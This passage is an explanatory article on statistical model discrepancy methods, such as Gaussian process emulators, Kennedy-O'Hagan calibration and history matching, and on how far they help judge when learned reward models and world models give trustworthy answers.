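# Model discrepancy methods for judging when learned reward and world models can be trusted

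## What does it mean for a learned model to be used outside its valid region?

Model discrepancy methods are statistical techniques for estimating how far a model's output is likely to be from the real quantity it represents. Statisticians developed them for computer models of physical systems such as the climate, which can take hours to run and never match reality exactly. Machine learning has a related problem, because developers often train a neural network to replace something too slow or expensive to consult every time, then query the network many thousands of times, sometimes on inputs unlike its training data. A learned model used this way is a proxy. Two common proxies are reward models, which score answers or actions to try to match human judgment, and world models, which predict what will happen after an action. A proxy produces a number for any input, even when that number is worthless,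 and users can't tell from the number alone whether it is.

### Simulators and emulators

A simulator is a computer program that represents a real system. The *Definition of Term* entry in the MUCM toolkit, an online manual for statisticians who analyze simulators, gives the example of a nuclear reactor. The inputs describe the reactor's design and fuel, and the outputs might include the heat it produces. Simulators are often too slow for the analyses people want to do. *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) points out that a thorough study of which inputs matter may need millions of runs, and a million one-second runs take eleven and a half days.

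The remedy is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a modest number of simulator runs. For any input, it gives a probability distribution over the simulator's output, with a best guess and a spread around it.

That leaves two gaps, one between the emulator and the simulator and another between the simulator and reality. The second never closes completely. The MUCM toolkit's *Discussion* of the subject attributes this gap in a climate model to simplified physics, processes that nobody knew to include, approximate solutions to the equations, and uncertain starting conditions. Analysts who ignore it get overconfident predictions, and they may also reject a useful model because it misses the data by an amount they should have expected. To avoid these errors, analysts represent the gap with a discrepancy term that has its own probability distribution.

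### Gaussian processes

The classic emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any runs, it describes a family of curves that the simulator's output might follow. Each run rules out the curves that miss the observed point. At any one input, the values of the remaining curves follow a normal distribution, whose mean is the best guess and whose variance measures the uncertainty around that guess.

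O'Hagan illustrates this with a simple curve. After two runs, the mean is a straight line through both points, inside a wide 95% band. After five runs, the mean follows the true curve and the band between the points almost disappears. The band has zero width at every run and widens quickly outside the range of the data.

Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give the formulas. For a new input $x^*$, after runs with outputs $\mathbf{y}$:

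$$\text{mean}(x^*) = m(x^*) + \mathbf{k}_*^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\text{variance}(x^*) = k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

Here $m(x^*)$ is the prior guess, made before any runs, for the output at the new input, and $\mathbf{m}$ holds the prior guesses for the outputs of the runs. The matrix $K$ contains the covariances among the runs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains the covariances between the new input and each run, and $k_{**}$ is the prior variance at the new input. Covariance usually falls as two inputs move apart.

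Suppose there is only one run, with output $y_1$. The prior mean is zero, the prior variance is $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between the new input and the run is $\rho$. The formulas then reduce to a mean of $\rho y_1$ and a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. At the run, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance is zero. Where $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance is three quarters of its prior value. Far from the run, $\rho$ is close to zero, so the emulator's mean and variance are close to their prior values.

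The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. So for a given covariance function, the variance depends only on where the runs were. A surprising output doesn't widen the band unless the statistician re-estimates the covariance function.

The MUCM toolkit's *Example* with a small climate simulator shows that an emulator can be overconfident even between its training runs. It trained the emulator on six runs, at evenly spaced strengths of sunlight from 1100 to 1300, which gave mean ocean temperatures between −48.85 and 4.77 degrees. At 1160, halfway between two of the runs, the emulator predicted a mean of −35.67 with a standard deviation of 1.34. The simulator gave −39.63, about three standard deviations away. After this and two other check runs were added to the training data, the rebuilt emulator's errors on three fresh inputs were all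 within two standard deviations.

The uncertainty in this example is epistemic, which means it comes from missing knowledge and more data could reduce it. The simulator has exactly one output at 1160, and running it there would reveal it. Irreducible, or aleatory, uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as the roll of a die, and more data only measure it more precisely. A sound model can have a lot of irreducible uncertainty. High epistemic uncertainty is the warning sign, because it means the model has little information about that query.

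### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores outputs or actions and is trained to predict human judgments. For language models, the training data usually consists of pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback, the prompt is a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator picks a response that names Rayleigh scattering over a vague one about light and "the atmosphere and stuff".

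Developers turn such picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the picks that annotators actually made have as high a probability as possible.

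The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Its predictions carry both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Even if the scores were exactly right, a response scored one point lower than another would still be picked 27% of the time, and no amount of data would change that. The epistemic uncertainty comes from errors in the scores.

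The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. The method also makes it easy to optimize a proxy too far. On school mathematics problems, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the winning score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

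### World models

A world model is a network that predicts what happens after an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a probability distribution, which in simplified notation is $P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$. Given the current state $s$ and the action $a$, it predicts the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ and the reward $r$.

That is a one-step prediction. To look further ahead, a program repeatedly feeds the predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction, producing a rollout. A planner rolls out many candidate action sequences and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome. In one experiment in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026), the planner drew 300 candidate sequences, rolled each out for five steps and selected the one with the lowest predicted cost.

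When a learned model predicts several steps ahead, its errors compound because each prediction starts from the previous, inexact one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough bound on the error after $H$ steps, of order $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step error and $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. With $L = 1.5$ and ten steps, the bound is more than a hundred times the one-step error. When $L$ is below 1, nearby states move closer together and the errors stay bounded.

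Ordinary neural networks used as reward models or world models do not come with a variance formula like the Gaussian process's. Exact Gaussian processes are hard to substitute for them because the computation needed to fit one grows with the cube of the number of training points. Developers usually train an ensemble instead. They train several networks for the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and treat the spread of the predictions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The quality of that estimate has to be tested empirically, and statisticians have long doubted how well neural networks estimate uncertainty. O'Hagan wrote in 2004 that neural networks typically allow for too little uncertainty between and beyond the training runs. In 2026, Collins and colleagues left neural networks out of their review, reasoning that in many practical settings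 the networks' uncertainty estimates are still less reliable than those of older methods.

### The valid region

The valid region of a proxy is the set of queries on which its error is small enough for a stated use. Write $f(q)$ for the proxy's answer to a query $q$, $t(q)$ for the true answer, $d$ for a measure of error that suits the use, and $\tau$ for the largest error the use can tolerate. The valid region is then

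$$V = \{\,q : d(f(q), t(q)) \le \tau\,\}$$

The intended use determines both $d$ and $\tau$, so one proxy can have many valid regions. The first climate emulator was off by about four degrees at 1160, which makes 1160 a valid query for a use that tolerates an error of five degrees but not for one that requires accuracy within one degree.

The neighborhood of the training data is a reasonable first guess at a model's valid region, but a model can also fail inside that neighborhood. The emulator did badly at 1160, which lies between two runs in the middle of the training range, because the temperature changes quickly there. A model can also stay accurate far beyond its training data when the data revealed a simple pattern that still holds there.

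The choice of $d$ matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose a reward model scores all N responses to some prompt two points too high. The error doesn't affect best-of-N selection, since the same response still has the highest score, but it would badly mislead a developer who releases only responses above a fixed score.

Experiments with world models provide evidence that the error measure $d$ has to fit the use, and that one-step error is the wrong $d$ for a planner. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of a world model for a simple task in which an agent must cross two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the more accurate models planned better. When the goal was 100 frames ahead, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin, and the other two ended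 up farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random. Singh trained with one random seed on one easy task, so the reversal may not generalize. But *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* also reports that models with similar one-step errors can differ substantially in how far their chosen plans fall short of the best candidate.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

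A proxy that used to work well can fail because the inputs have changed or because the right answers have changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to outcomes stays the same. For three training runs, Singh accidentally tested on 32-pixel debugging images that looked almost identical to the real ones. By the model's internal measure, these images were twenty-five times farther from the training images than the training images were from one another, and planning did worse than random. A standard check, which reads the agent's position from the network's internal representation, gave near-perfect results throughout.

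Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines which answer is better for a given input, so the better answer can change even when the input stays the same. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The annotator preferred the response naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. An annotator in 2017, when Zuma was in office, would presumably have chosen the response naming Zuma.

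An uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data may detect covariate shift. It can't detect concept shift, because the query can be identical to a training example, where the estimate is lowest. Concept shift can also occur in physical environments. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that physical systems change constantly and that a fixed world model will struggle to keep up.

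### Checking a proxy against the original

A statistician who doubts an emulator can run the simulator again. The MUCM toolkit's *Thread* on building emulators mentions a common rule of thumb of ten initial runs per input, then recommends extra runs to check the emulator. If the check finds problems, it often recommends rebuilding the emulator with more runs. The simulator may be slow, but if it is deterministic, it returns the same exact answer to a query every time. For the remaining gap between simulator and reality, the statistician has physical observations and a program whose simplifications an expert can list.

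A reward model stands in directly for human judgment, with no simulator in between, so the basic way to check its scores on matters of preference is to ask people. Their answers are expensive and come as comparisons rather than scores, and two people may disagree about the same pair. There is also no set of equations that an expert could go through to see what the network leaves out. World models vary in how easily they can be checked. Singh's two rooms exist only in software, so anyone can replay a plan there and see where the agent ends up, whereas every check on a physical robot requires a real action.

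Two questions determine whether the statisticians' tools work for neural proxies. The first is whether discrepancy terms, variance estimates and implausibility screening (a test that discards model settings whose predictions miss the observations by too much) can flag a reward model's or world model's wrong answers before anyone acts on them. The second is where these tools fail, given that the inputs may have thousands of dimensions and an optimizer may be searching them for the highest score.

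## How does a discrepancy term represent what a model gets wrong?

A discrepancy term represents the gap between a simulator and reality. The standard version comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), which tried it on data from a radiation release at Tomsk. Analysts at the time usually adjusted a simulator's settings until it fitted the observations, then made predictions as if those settings were exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan carried the remaining uncertainty about the settings into the predictions. They also used the simulator's errors on the observed data to correct its predictions.

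### The Kennedy-O'Hagan model

A simulator has two kinds of input. Control inputs $x$ are conditions that an experimenter can set or measure. Parameters $\theta$ are numbers that the simulator needs but nobody can measure in the experiment. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) gives the example of spot welding, in which electrodes press two metal sheets together and a current melts a small nugget that joins them. The load and the current are control inputs. The electrical resistance where the sheets touch is a parameter. Calibrating this parameter means choosing its value by comparing simulated nuggets with real ones.

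Kennedy and O'Hagan describe an observation $z_i$, made at input $x_i$, as a sum:

$$z_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output at the best parameter setting. The discrepancy $\delta(x_i)$ is the difference between that output and reality. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error, which is independent across observations and has variance $v$. The original model also multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown constant, but most later work sets the constant to 1, according to *A review on computer model calibration* (Sung and Tuo, 2024).

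The function $\delta$ is unknown, so the analyst gives it a Gaussian process prior. The prior mean is often zero, which means the analyst has no view on whether the simulator's output is too high or too low. The prior variance $\sigma^2$ describes how large the simulator's errors might be, and the correlation function describes how quickly they change with $x$. If the simulator is slow, the analyst emulates it with a second Gaussian process. Kennedy and O'Hagan assume the two processes are independent.

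To fit the model, the analyst picks a candidate $\theta$, computes the simulator's output at every observed input, and subtracts it from the observations to get the residuals. If the candidate is right, the residuals should look like discrepancy plus noise. The two can be distinguished because discrepancy makes neighboring residuals similar and noise does not. The residuals follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $K + vI$, where $K$ holds the prior covariances of the discrepancy at the observed inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the probability density of the residuals by the prior density of $\theta$ gives the posterior density, up to a constant. A computer repeats this calculation for many values of $\theta$, $\sigma^2$, $v$ and the correlation settings.

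When a simulator takes a lot of computation to run, some analysts fit the emulator to the simulator runs alone and then hold it fixed. If the emulator were also fitted to the physical data, it could match those data by departing from the simulator, which would hide some of the discrepancy.

For a given $\theta$, the fitted model's best guess about reality at a new input $x^*$ is

$$\text{mean}(x^*) = f(x^*,\theta) + \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + vI)^{-1}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{f}_\theta)$$

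where $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the discrepancy's covariances between the new input and the observed ones, and $\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{f}_\theta$ is the list of residuals. With a single observation, the correction after the plus sign becomes

$$\rho\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v}\,(z_1 - f(x_1,\theta))$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the discrepancies at the two inputs. Suppose the simulator gave 10, the measurement was 12, and the discrepancy variance is four times the noise variance. At the same input, the model adds 1.6 to the simulator's output. Where the correlation is 0.5 it adds 0.8, and far away it adds nothing. The full prediction averages over the plausible values of $\theta$.

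### A straight line fitted to a curve

Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan studied how this works on a deliberately simple case in 2014. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the details. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator is a straight line, $f(x,\beta) = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output follows a curve:

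$$\text{reality}(x) = \frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}$$

The curve starts with a slope of 0.65 and falls further below the line as effort increases. At $x=1.5$ the line gives 0.975 and the machine produces 0.907. At $x=6$ the line gives 3.9 and the machine produces 3.0.

O'Hagan first estimated $\beta$ with no discrepancy term, using noisy observations from three ranges of effort. Standard deviations are in brackets.

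| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations on the highest range, the estimate is more than 17 standard deviations below the truth. One estimate, from 31 observations at low effort, is close to 0.65 by chance, but it moves away again with more data. As observations are added, the estimates in each column approach the slope of the straight line that best fits the curve over that range. That slope differs from the efficiency, so more data make the analyst more certain of the wrong value.

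O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.17, at time 2.24. A simulator with the wrong cooling law, fitted to 91 observations from times 0.1 to 1, predicted a peak of 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55. Fitting it to observations from 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, gave a much closer prediction of 11.85. But this fit also gave the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.77 against a true value of 10, so predicting the peak well did not mean the parameter was accurate.

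### What the discrepancy term changes

O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term to the model of the simple machine and gave the term an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian process prior. The posterior distribution of $\beta$ became much broader, and more data no longer narrowed it around a wrong value. This vague prior removed most of the overconfidence, but the posterior still missed the true efficiency of 0.65.

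Predictions within the observed range improved much more. When fitted to observations of efforts up to 4, the model with a discrepancy term predicted the machine's output at $x=1.5$ well, and more data improved the prediction. Without the discrepancy term, even unlimited data from that range would give a prediction of $0.565 \times 1.5 = 0.848$ with no stated uncertainty, although the true output is 0.907.

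At $x=6$, outside the observed range, extra observations below 4 didn't help. The prediction was still acceptable, but O'Hagan reports that predictions got worse at higher efforts. Prediction intervals for extrapolation are wide and may still be too narrow.

An informative prior adds knowledge about the shape of the error. Someone who understands friction might expect no loss at zero effort and increasing losses after that. O'Hagan encoded this by requiring the discrepancy to have value zero and slope zero at $x=0$, and a negative slope at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$. The true discrepancy meets all of these conditions, since subtracting the line from the curve gives

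$$\delta(x) = -\frac{0.0325x^2}{1+0.05x}$$

The condition on the slope at zero matters most for $\beta$. If the discrepancy is flat at the origin, the slope of reality there must equal $\beta$, so observations at low effort can reveal the efficiency. O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of getting both the parameter and extrapolations right, but that extrapolation requires even better knowledge. The four conditions help show why, because none of them applies beyond $x=1.5$, so they barely constrain the size of the losses at $x=6$.

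### Why the data can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy

Once the model includes a free discrepancy function, every value of $\beta$ can fit the machine perfectly, because the discrepancy can equal the machine's true output minus the line. The table shows this for three efficiencies.

| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if $\beta=0.65$ | Discrepancy if $\beta=0.565$ | Discrepancy if $\beta=0.5$ |
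|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | 0.052 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.093 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 3.000 | −0.900 | −0.390 | 0.000 |

In every row, each efficiency and its discrepancy add up to the same output. Observations measure only the sum, so no number of them can show which column is right. Statisticians say the parameter and the discrepancy are confounded.

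The prior therefore determines the choice between columns. A zero-mean Gaussian process favors small, smooth errors. Up to $x=4$, the true efficiency requires an error that grows to −0.433, while an efficiency of 0.565 requires errors no larger than about 0.1. A prior that contains no information about friction will tend to favor the smaller errors, and therefore the wrong efficiency. Collins and colleagues point out that the discrepancy prior can continue to influence the parameter estimate however much data the analyst collects.

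Sung and Tuo quote a warning from Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper against reading calibrated parameters as true physical values. Whether such a misreading matters depends on the kind of parameter. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) both distinguish physical parameters, which have a meaning in the underlying science, from tuning parameters, which exist to make the simulator fit. An engineer who wants to know the machine's efficiency has a serious problem, but one who only wants to predict its output at moderate effort may not.

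### Tuo and Wu's criticism

Tuo and Wu asked what the Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate converges to as observations fill the input region. To get an exact answer, they studied a simplified version with a fast simulator, no measurement noise, a fixed correlation function and maximum likelihood in place of a full Bayesian analysis. In this version, the estimate is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\mathbf{e}_\theta^\top \Phi^{-1} \mathbf{e}_\theta$$

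where $\mathbf{e}_\theta$ lists the simulator's errors at the observed inputs and $\Phi$ holds the prior correlations between those inputs. The inverse matrix makes this very different from adding up squared errors. It penalizes an error heavily if the error changes faster than the prior expects, even if it is small.

The estimate provably converges to the $\theta$ whose error is smallest in a norm defined by the correlation function, which penalizes rapid oscillation. Two analysts who choose different correlation functions can therefore get different estimates even with unlimited data, and neither estimate is necessarily the $\theta$ that brings the simulator closest to reality on average.

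One of Tuo and Wu's examples shows how much the two criteria can differ. It compares three simulators of a system on inputs from −1 to 1. Two have large, slowly varying errors with a root-mean-square size of about 3.2, and the third has an error of $\sin 2\pi x$, with a root-mean-square size of about 0.7. On 11 evenly spaced observations, the quantity that the method minimizes was about 13 and 58 for the first two simulators and 17,979 for the third. The method therefore selected the first simulator, although its error is larger than the third one's at every input. It also selected the first simulator when they estimated the correlation length from the data over the range they examined.

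The errors in this example were deliberately built to cause trouble, two of them from the correlation function itself, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The method is also partly defensible, because the discrepancy term can easily correct a large, smooth error whose shape is clear from a few observations, while a rapidly oscillating error requires closely spaced observations. The first simulator is a poor choice for someone who will use it uncorrected, but a more reasonable one for someone who will add the estimated discrepancy.

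### Why prediction can still work

Tuo and Wu later made a version of that defense precise. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that the corrected prediction converges to reality even when the parameter estimate doesn't converge to anything useful. Without measurement noise, once the observations are dense enough, the error at any input in the region is at most

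$$C\,h^{\nu}\,\|e_\theta\|$$

where $C$ is a constant and $h$ is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest observation. The exponent $\nu$, at least 1, reflects how smooth the prior assumes the discrepancy to be. The last factor measures the size and roughness of the simulator's error. If $\nu$ is 2, halving the largest gap divides the bound by four.

The bound holds for every allowed $\theta$, so a wrong parameter does little harm to predictions. A better parameter reduces the last factor but leaves the power of $h$ unchanged. The Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate tends toward the $\theta$ that minimizes the error norm, so the tendency that Tuo and Wu criticized in estimation can help with prediction. With enough observations, even a bad simulator is adequate for prediction if its error is smooth enough, because the discrepancy term learns the real system almost entirely from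 the data.

Tuo and Wu proved a similar result for noisy observations. Both results assume a particular family of correlation functions, a simulator that is fast to run, and a true error at least as smooth as the prior requires. They also assume that observations fill the region. For the simple machine, dense observations of efforts between 0 and 4 guarantee good predictions within that range, but the theorems don't cover predictions at an effort of 6.

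### Remedies for confounding

Every remedy adds something that the observations don't contain. An informative prior adds knowledge of the error's shape, as in the friction example. It is the only main remedy meant to recover the true physical value, and it works only if that knowledge is correct.

$L_2$ calibration, proposed by Tuo and Wu, seeks the $\theta$ that minimizes the average squared difference between simulator and reality over the input region. It first fits a smooth curve to the physical observations without using the simulator, then chooses the $\theta$ that brings the simulator closest to that curve. Sung and Tuo tried it on 31 noisy simulated observations for which the best $\theta$ was −0.179. $L_2$ calibration gave −0.184, and the Kennedy-O'Hagan method gave −0.082. That is only one data set, but Tuo and Wu also proved that $L_2$ calibration converges to its target under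 conditions that include a unique best $\theta$ and a smooth real system.

The value that $L_2$ calibration targets may not be the one a scientist wants. For the simple machine with efforts from 0.1 to 4, the target is about 0.565, the value ordinary least squares would approach with unlimited, evenly spread data. With efforts from 2 to 6, it is about 0.529. Neither value is the machine's efficiency, although $L_2$ calibration would estimate both reliably.

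Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, keeps the Gaussian process but builds the definition of the parameter into it. If $\theta$ minimizes the average squared error, then a tiny change in $\theta$ can't reduce that error any further. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\int \frac{\partial f(x,\theta)}{\partial \theta}\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$$

The discrepancy must be orthogonal to the simulator's sensitivity to its parameters, which means it can't contain any error that a small adjustment of the parameters would remove. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior doesn't impose this condition, so it gives weight to discrepancies that contradict the definition of $\theta$. Plumlee excludes these discrepancies by subtracting a term from the prior covariance.

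Plumlee's test case is a falling ball. The simulator ignores air resistance, and eight observations cover times between 0 and 1. With the ordinary prior, the posterior distribution of the simulator's path stayed wide even when the measurement noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05. With the orthogonal prior, it narrowed as the noise fell, and at 0.05 it was hard to distinguish from the real path. The orthogonal prior takes more computation and assumes that one best setting exists and doesn't lie on the edge of the allowed range. It also requires the simulator's derivatives, or an emulator that supplies them.

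For the simple machine, the sensitivity $\partial f/\partial\beta$ is $x$, so the condition becomes $\int x\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$. At the true efficiency, the discrepancy is negative at every positive effort, so the integral can't be zero and the orthogonal prior rules out that value. This is consistent with Plumlee's paper, which treats the parameter as a product of the real system, the simulator and the chosen measure of error, and does not claim to recover physical constants.

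Collecting different data can also reduce confounding. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists using several outputs or operating conditions as one way to do this. A parameter that affects several outputs has to fit all of them at once, so fewer combinations of parameter and discrepancy match the data. This helps only if the analyst can assume something about how the discrepancies in the outputs are related, because a separate, unconstrained discrepancy for each output could absorb any mismatch.

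### Two meanings of calibration

Parameter calibration means fitting $\theta$ to observations. Machine learning researchers usually use "calibration" to mean the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a method has good probability calibration, its 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time.

Fitting the observations well does not ensure that the parameter estimate is correct. With 91 observations of efforts from 2 to 6 and no discrepancy term, O'Hagan's estimate of the efficiency has a 95% interval of roughly 0.514 to 0.542. This is well below the true value of 0.65, even though the line fits the observations about as well as a line through the origin can.

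For noisy data, Tuo and Wu show that the variance of the Kennedy-O'Hagan prediction for a new measurement converges to the variance of the measurement noise. This is the correct limit, since no method can predict the noise itself. But the result assumes unlimited data and requires the ratio of noise variance to discrepancy variance to change at a prescribed rate as the data grow. To check the probability calibration of predictions, an analyst with 30 observations still has to set some aside and count how often the prediction intervals contain them. If the held-out observations come from the same range as the rest, the count is evidence about calibration only in that range.

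### Can a discrepancy learned in one range be used in another?

A discrepancy learned in one range applies to another only as far as the prior connects the two. With the usual prior, the correction fades as the new input moves away from the observations, and the prediction returns to that of the bare simulator. Knowing the correct physical parameter doesn't make extrapolation safe once the correction has faded. For the simple machine at $x=6$, where the true value is 3.0, the bare line gives 3.9 if $\beta$ is 0.65, 3.39 if it is 0.565, and 3.0 if it is 0.5. The true efficiency, 0.65, therefore gives the worst prediction of the three.

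For this machine, an analyst can't assume that even the typical size of the error carries over from low efforts to high ones. The MUCM toolkit makes a related distinction between learning the discrepancy's actual values and learning the parameters of the distribution they come from. The usual Gaussian process prior assumes that the typical size is the same everywhere, but here it is much larger at high efforts. At the true efficiency, the error never exceeds 0.433 for efforts up to 4, but it reaches 0.9 at an effort of 6 and 6.5 at an effort of 20. An interval based on the errors seen below 4 would eventually be far too narrow, and the analyst couldn't detect this from observations below 4.

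The falling ball shows how a close fit can hide the same problem. Over times from 0 to 1, the simulator follows the real path better with a gravitational acceleration of 6 and an initial velocity of −1.5 than with the true values of 10 and −1, because the false values make up for the missing air resistance. At time 2, however, they give a speed of 13.5, while drag keeps the real ball from ever exceeding about 7.1. An analyst who knew about drag could avoid that error, most directly by adding drag to the simulator.

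## How does implausibility screening rule out bad settings of a model?

Implausibility screening, also known as history matching, discards every setting of a simulator's parameters whose predictions miss the observations by more than the acknowledged uncertainties can explain. Unlike calibration, it doesn't estimate the parameters. The MUCM toolkit lists applications to oil reservoirs in the 1990s and later to galaxy formation.

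The aim is to find all the settings that could match the data. Vernon, Liu and colleagues (2016) warn in *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models* that when one setting fits well, others may fit just as well and have very different biological implications. Their model of hormones in plant roots has 32 parameters, so a brute-force search is impractical. Running a one-second simulator once at every corner of the parameter space would take about 136 years. An emulator makes the search feasible.

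### The procedure

History matching repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose parameter settings that spread evenly over the allowed ranges, and run the simulator at each one.
2. Fit an emulator to these runs, and check its predictions against extra runs that played no part in the fit.
3. Use the emulator to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of settings.
4. Discard the settings whose implausibility exceeds a cutoff, usually 3.
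5. Run the simulator at new settings in the region that remains, and go back to step 2.

Each pass through the cycle is a wave. The settings that remain make up the not-ruled-out-yet region, which many papers call the "non-implausible" region.

### The implausibility formula

Implausibility is the gap between prediction and observation, divided by the standard deviation of all the acknowledged uncertainty:

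$$I(\theta) = \frac{|z - \mathrm{E}f(\theta)|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{emulator}} + V_{\text{observation}} + V_{\text{discrepancy}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the observation and $\mathrm{E}f(\theta)$ is the emulator's mean prediction at setting $\theta$. The three variances describe the emulator's uncertainty at that setting, the measurement error and the discrepancy. Adding them assumes the errors are independent.

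Suppose the observation is 10 and the emulator's mean for some setting is 14. The standard deviations are 1 for the emulator, 0.5 for the observation and 1 for the discrepancy. Then

$$I = \frac{|10-14|}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 1}} = \frac{4}{1.5} = 2.67$$

This is below 3, so the analyst keeps the setting. An analyst who assumed the simulator was perfect would leave out the discrepancy, get an implausibility of 3.58 and discard the same setting. Ignoring discrepancy therefore makes the screening stricter and can rule out settings that should be kept.

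In history matching, the discrepancy is usually a variance that the analyst has to choose before screening, rather than a whole function as in the Kennedy-O'Hagan model. Vernon and colleagues suggest varying things that the simulator normally holds fixed, such as its starting conditions, to get a lower bound on this variance. Often the choice is a matter of judgment. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) screened two models of how quarks and gluons form larger particles. They allowed for a discrepancy of 1% to 3% of each observation, on top of the simulator's random variation, and acknowledged that this size is difficult to derive.

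Some analysts deliberately set discrepancy to zero. O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) did this for Covasim, a simulator of COVID-19 spread, in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*. Their reason was that earlier work had already found many runs that matched the data, and they noted that setting discrepancy to zero rules out more settings.

### Why the cutoff is 3

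The usual cutoff of three standard deviations comes from a theorem about distributions with a single peak. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, gives a short proof that at most 4/81 of such a distribution, or 4.9%, lies three or more standard deviations from its mean. The distribution must be continuous but can be skewed or have heavy tails. Without the single peak, the best general bound is Chebyshev's, which allows 11%. For a normal distribution, the figure is about 0.3%.

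If a setting matches reality as well as the stated uncertainties allow, a comparison with one observation will wrongly rule it out less than 5% of the time. The analyst doesn't have to assume the errors are normal, which is useful because nobody knows the shape of a discrepancy's distribution.

The analyst has to get the variances roughly right. In the example, raising the discrepancy's standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the implausibility from 2.67 to 1.75. The theorem also covers only one comparison at a time, but analysts with several outputs often screen on the largest implausibility. Iskauskas and colleagues stress that the surviving region has no coverage probability, so a cutoff of 3 doesn't mean the region contains the best setting with 95% probability.

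### Why the screening takes several waves

The first emulator covers the whole parameter space with few runs, so its own uncertainty protects many bad settings. In the example, the emulator accounts for 1 of the 2.25 units of variance. Suppose the analyst runs more simulations in the surviving region, and the second-wave emulator still predicts 14 but with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the original discrepancy, the implausibility becomes

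$$I = \frac{4}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.25 + 1}} = 3.52$$

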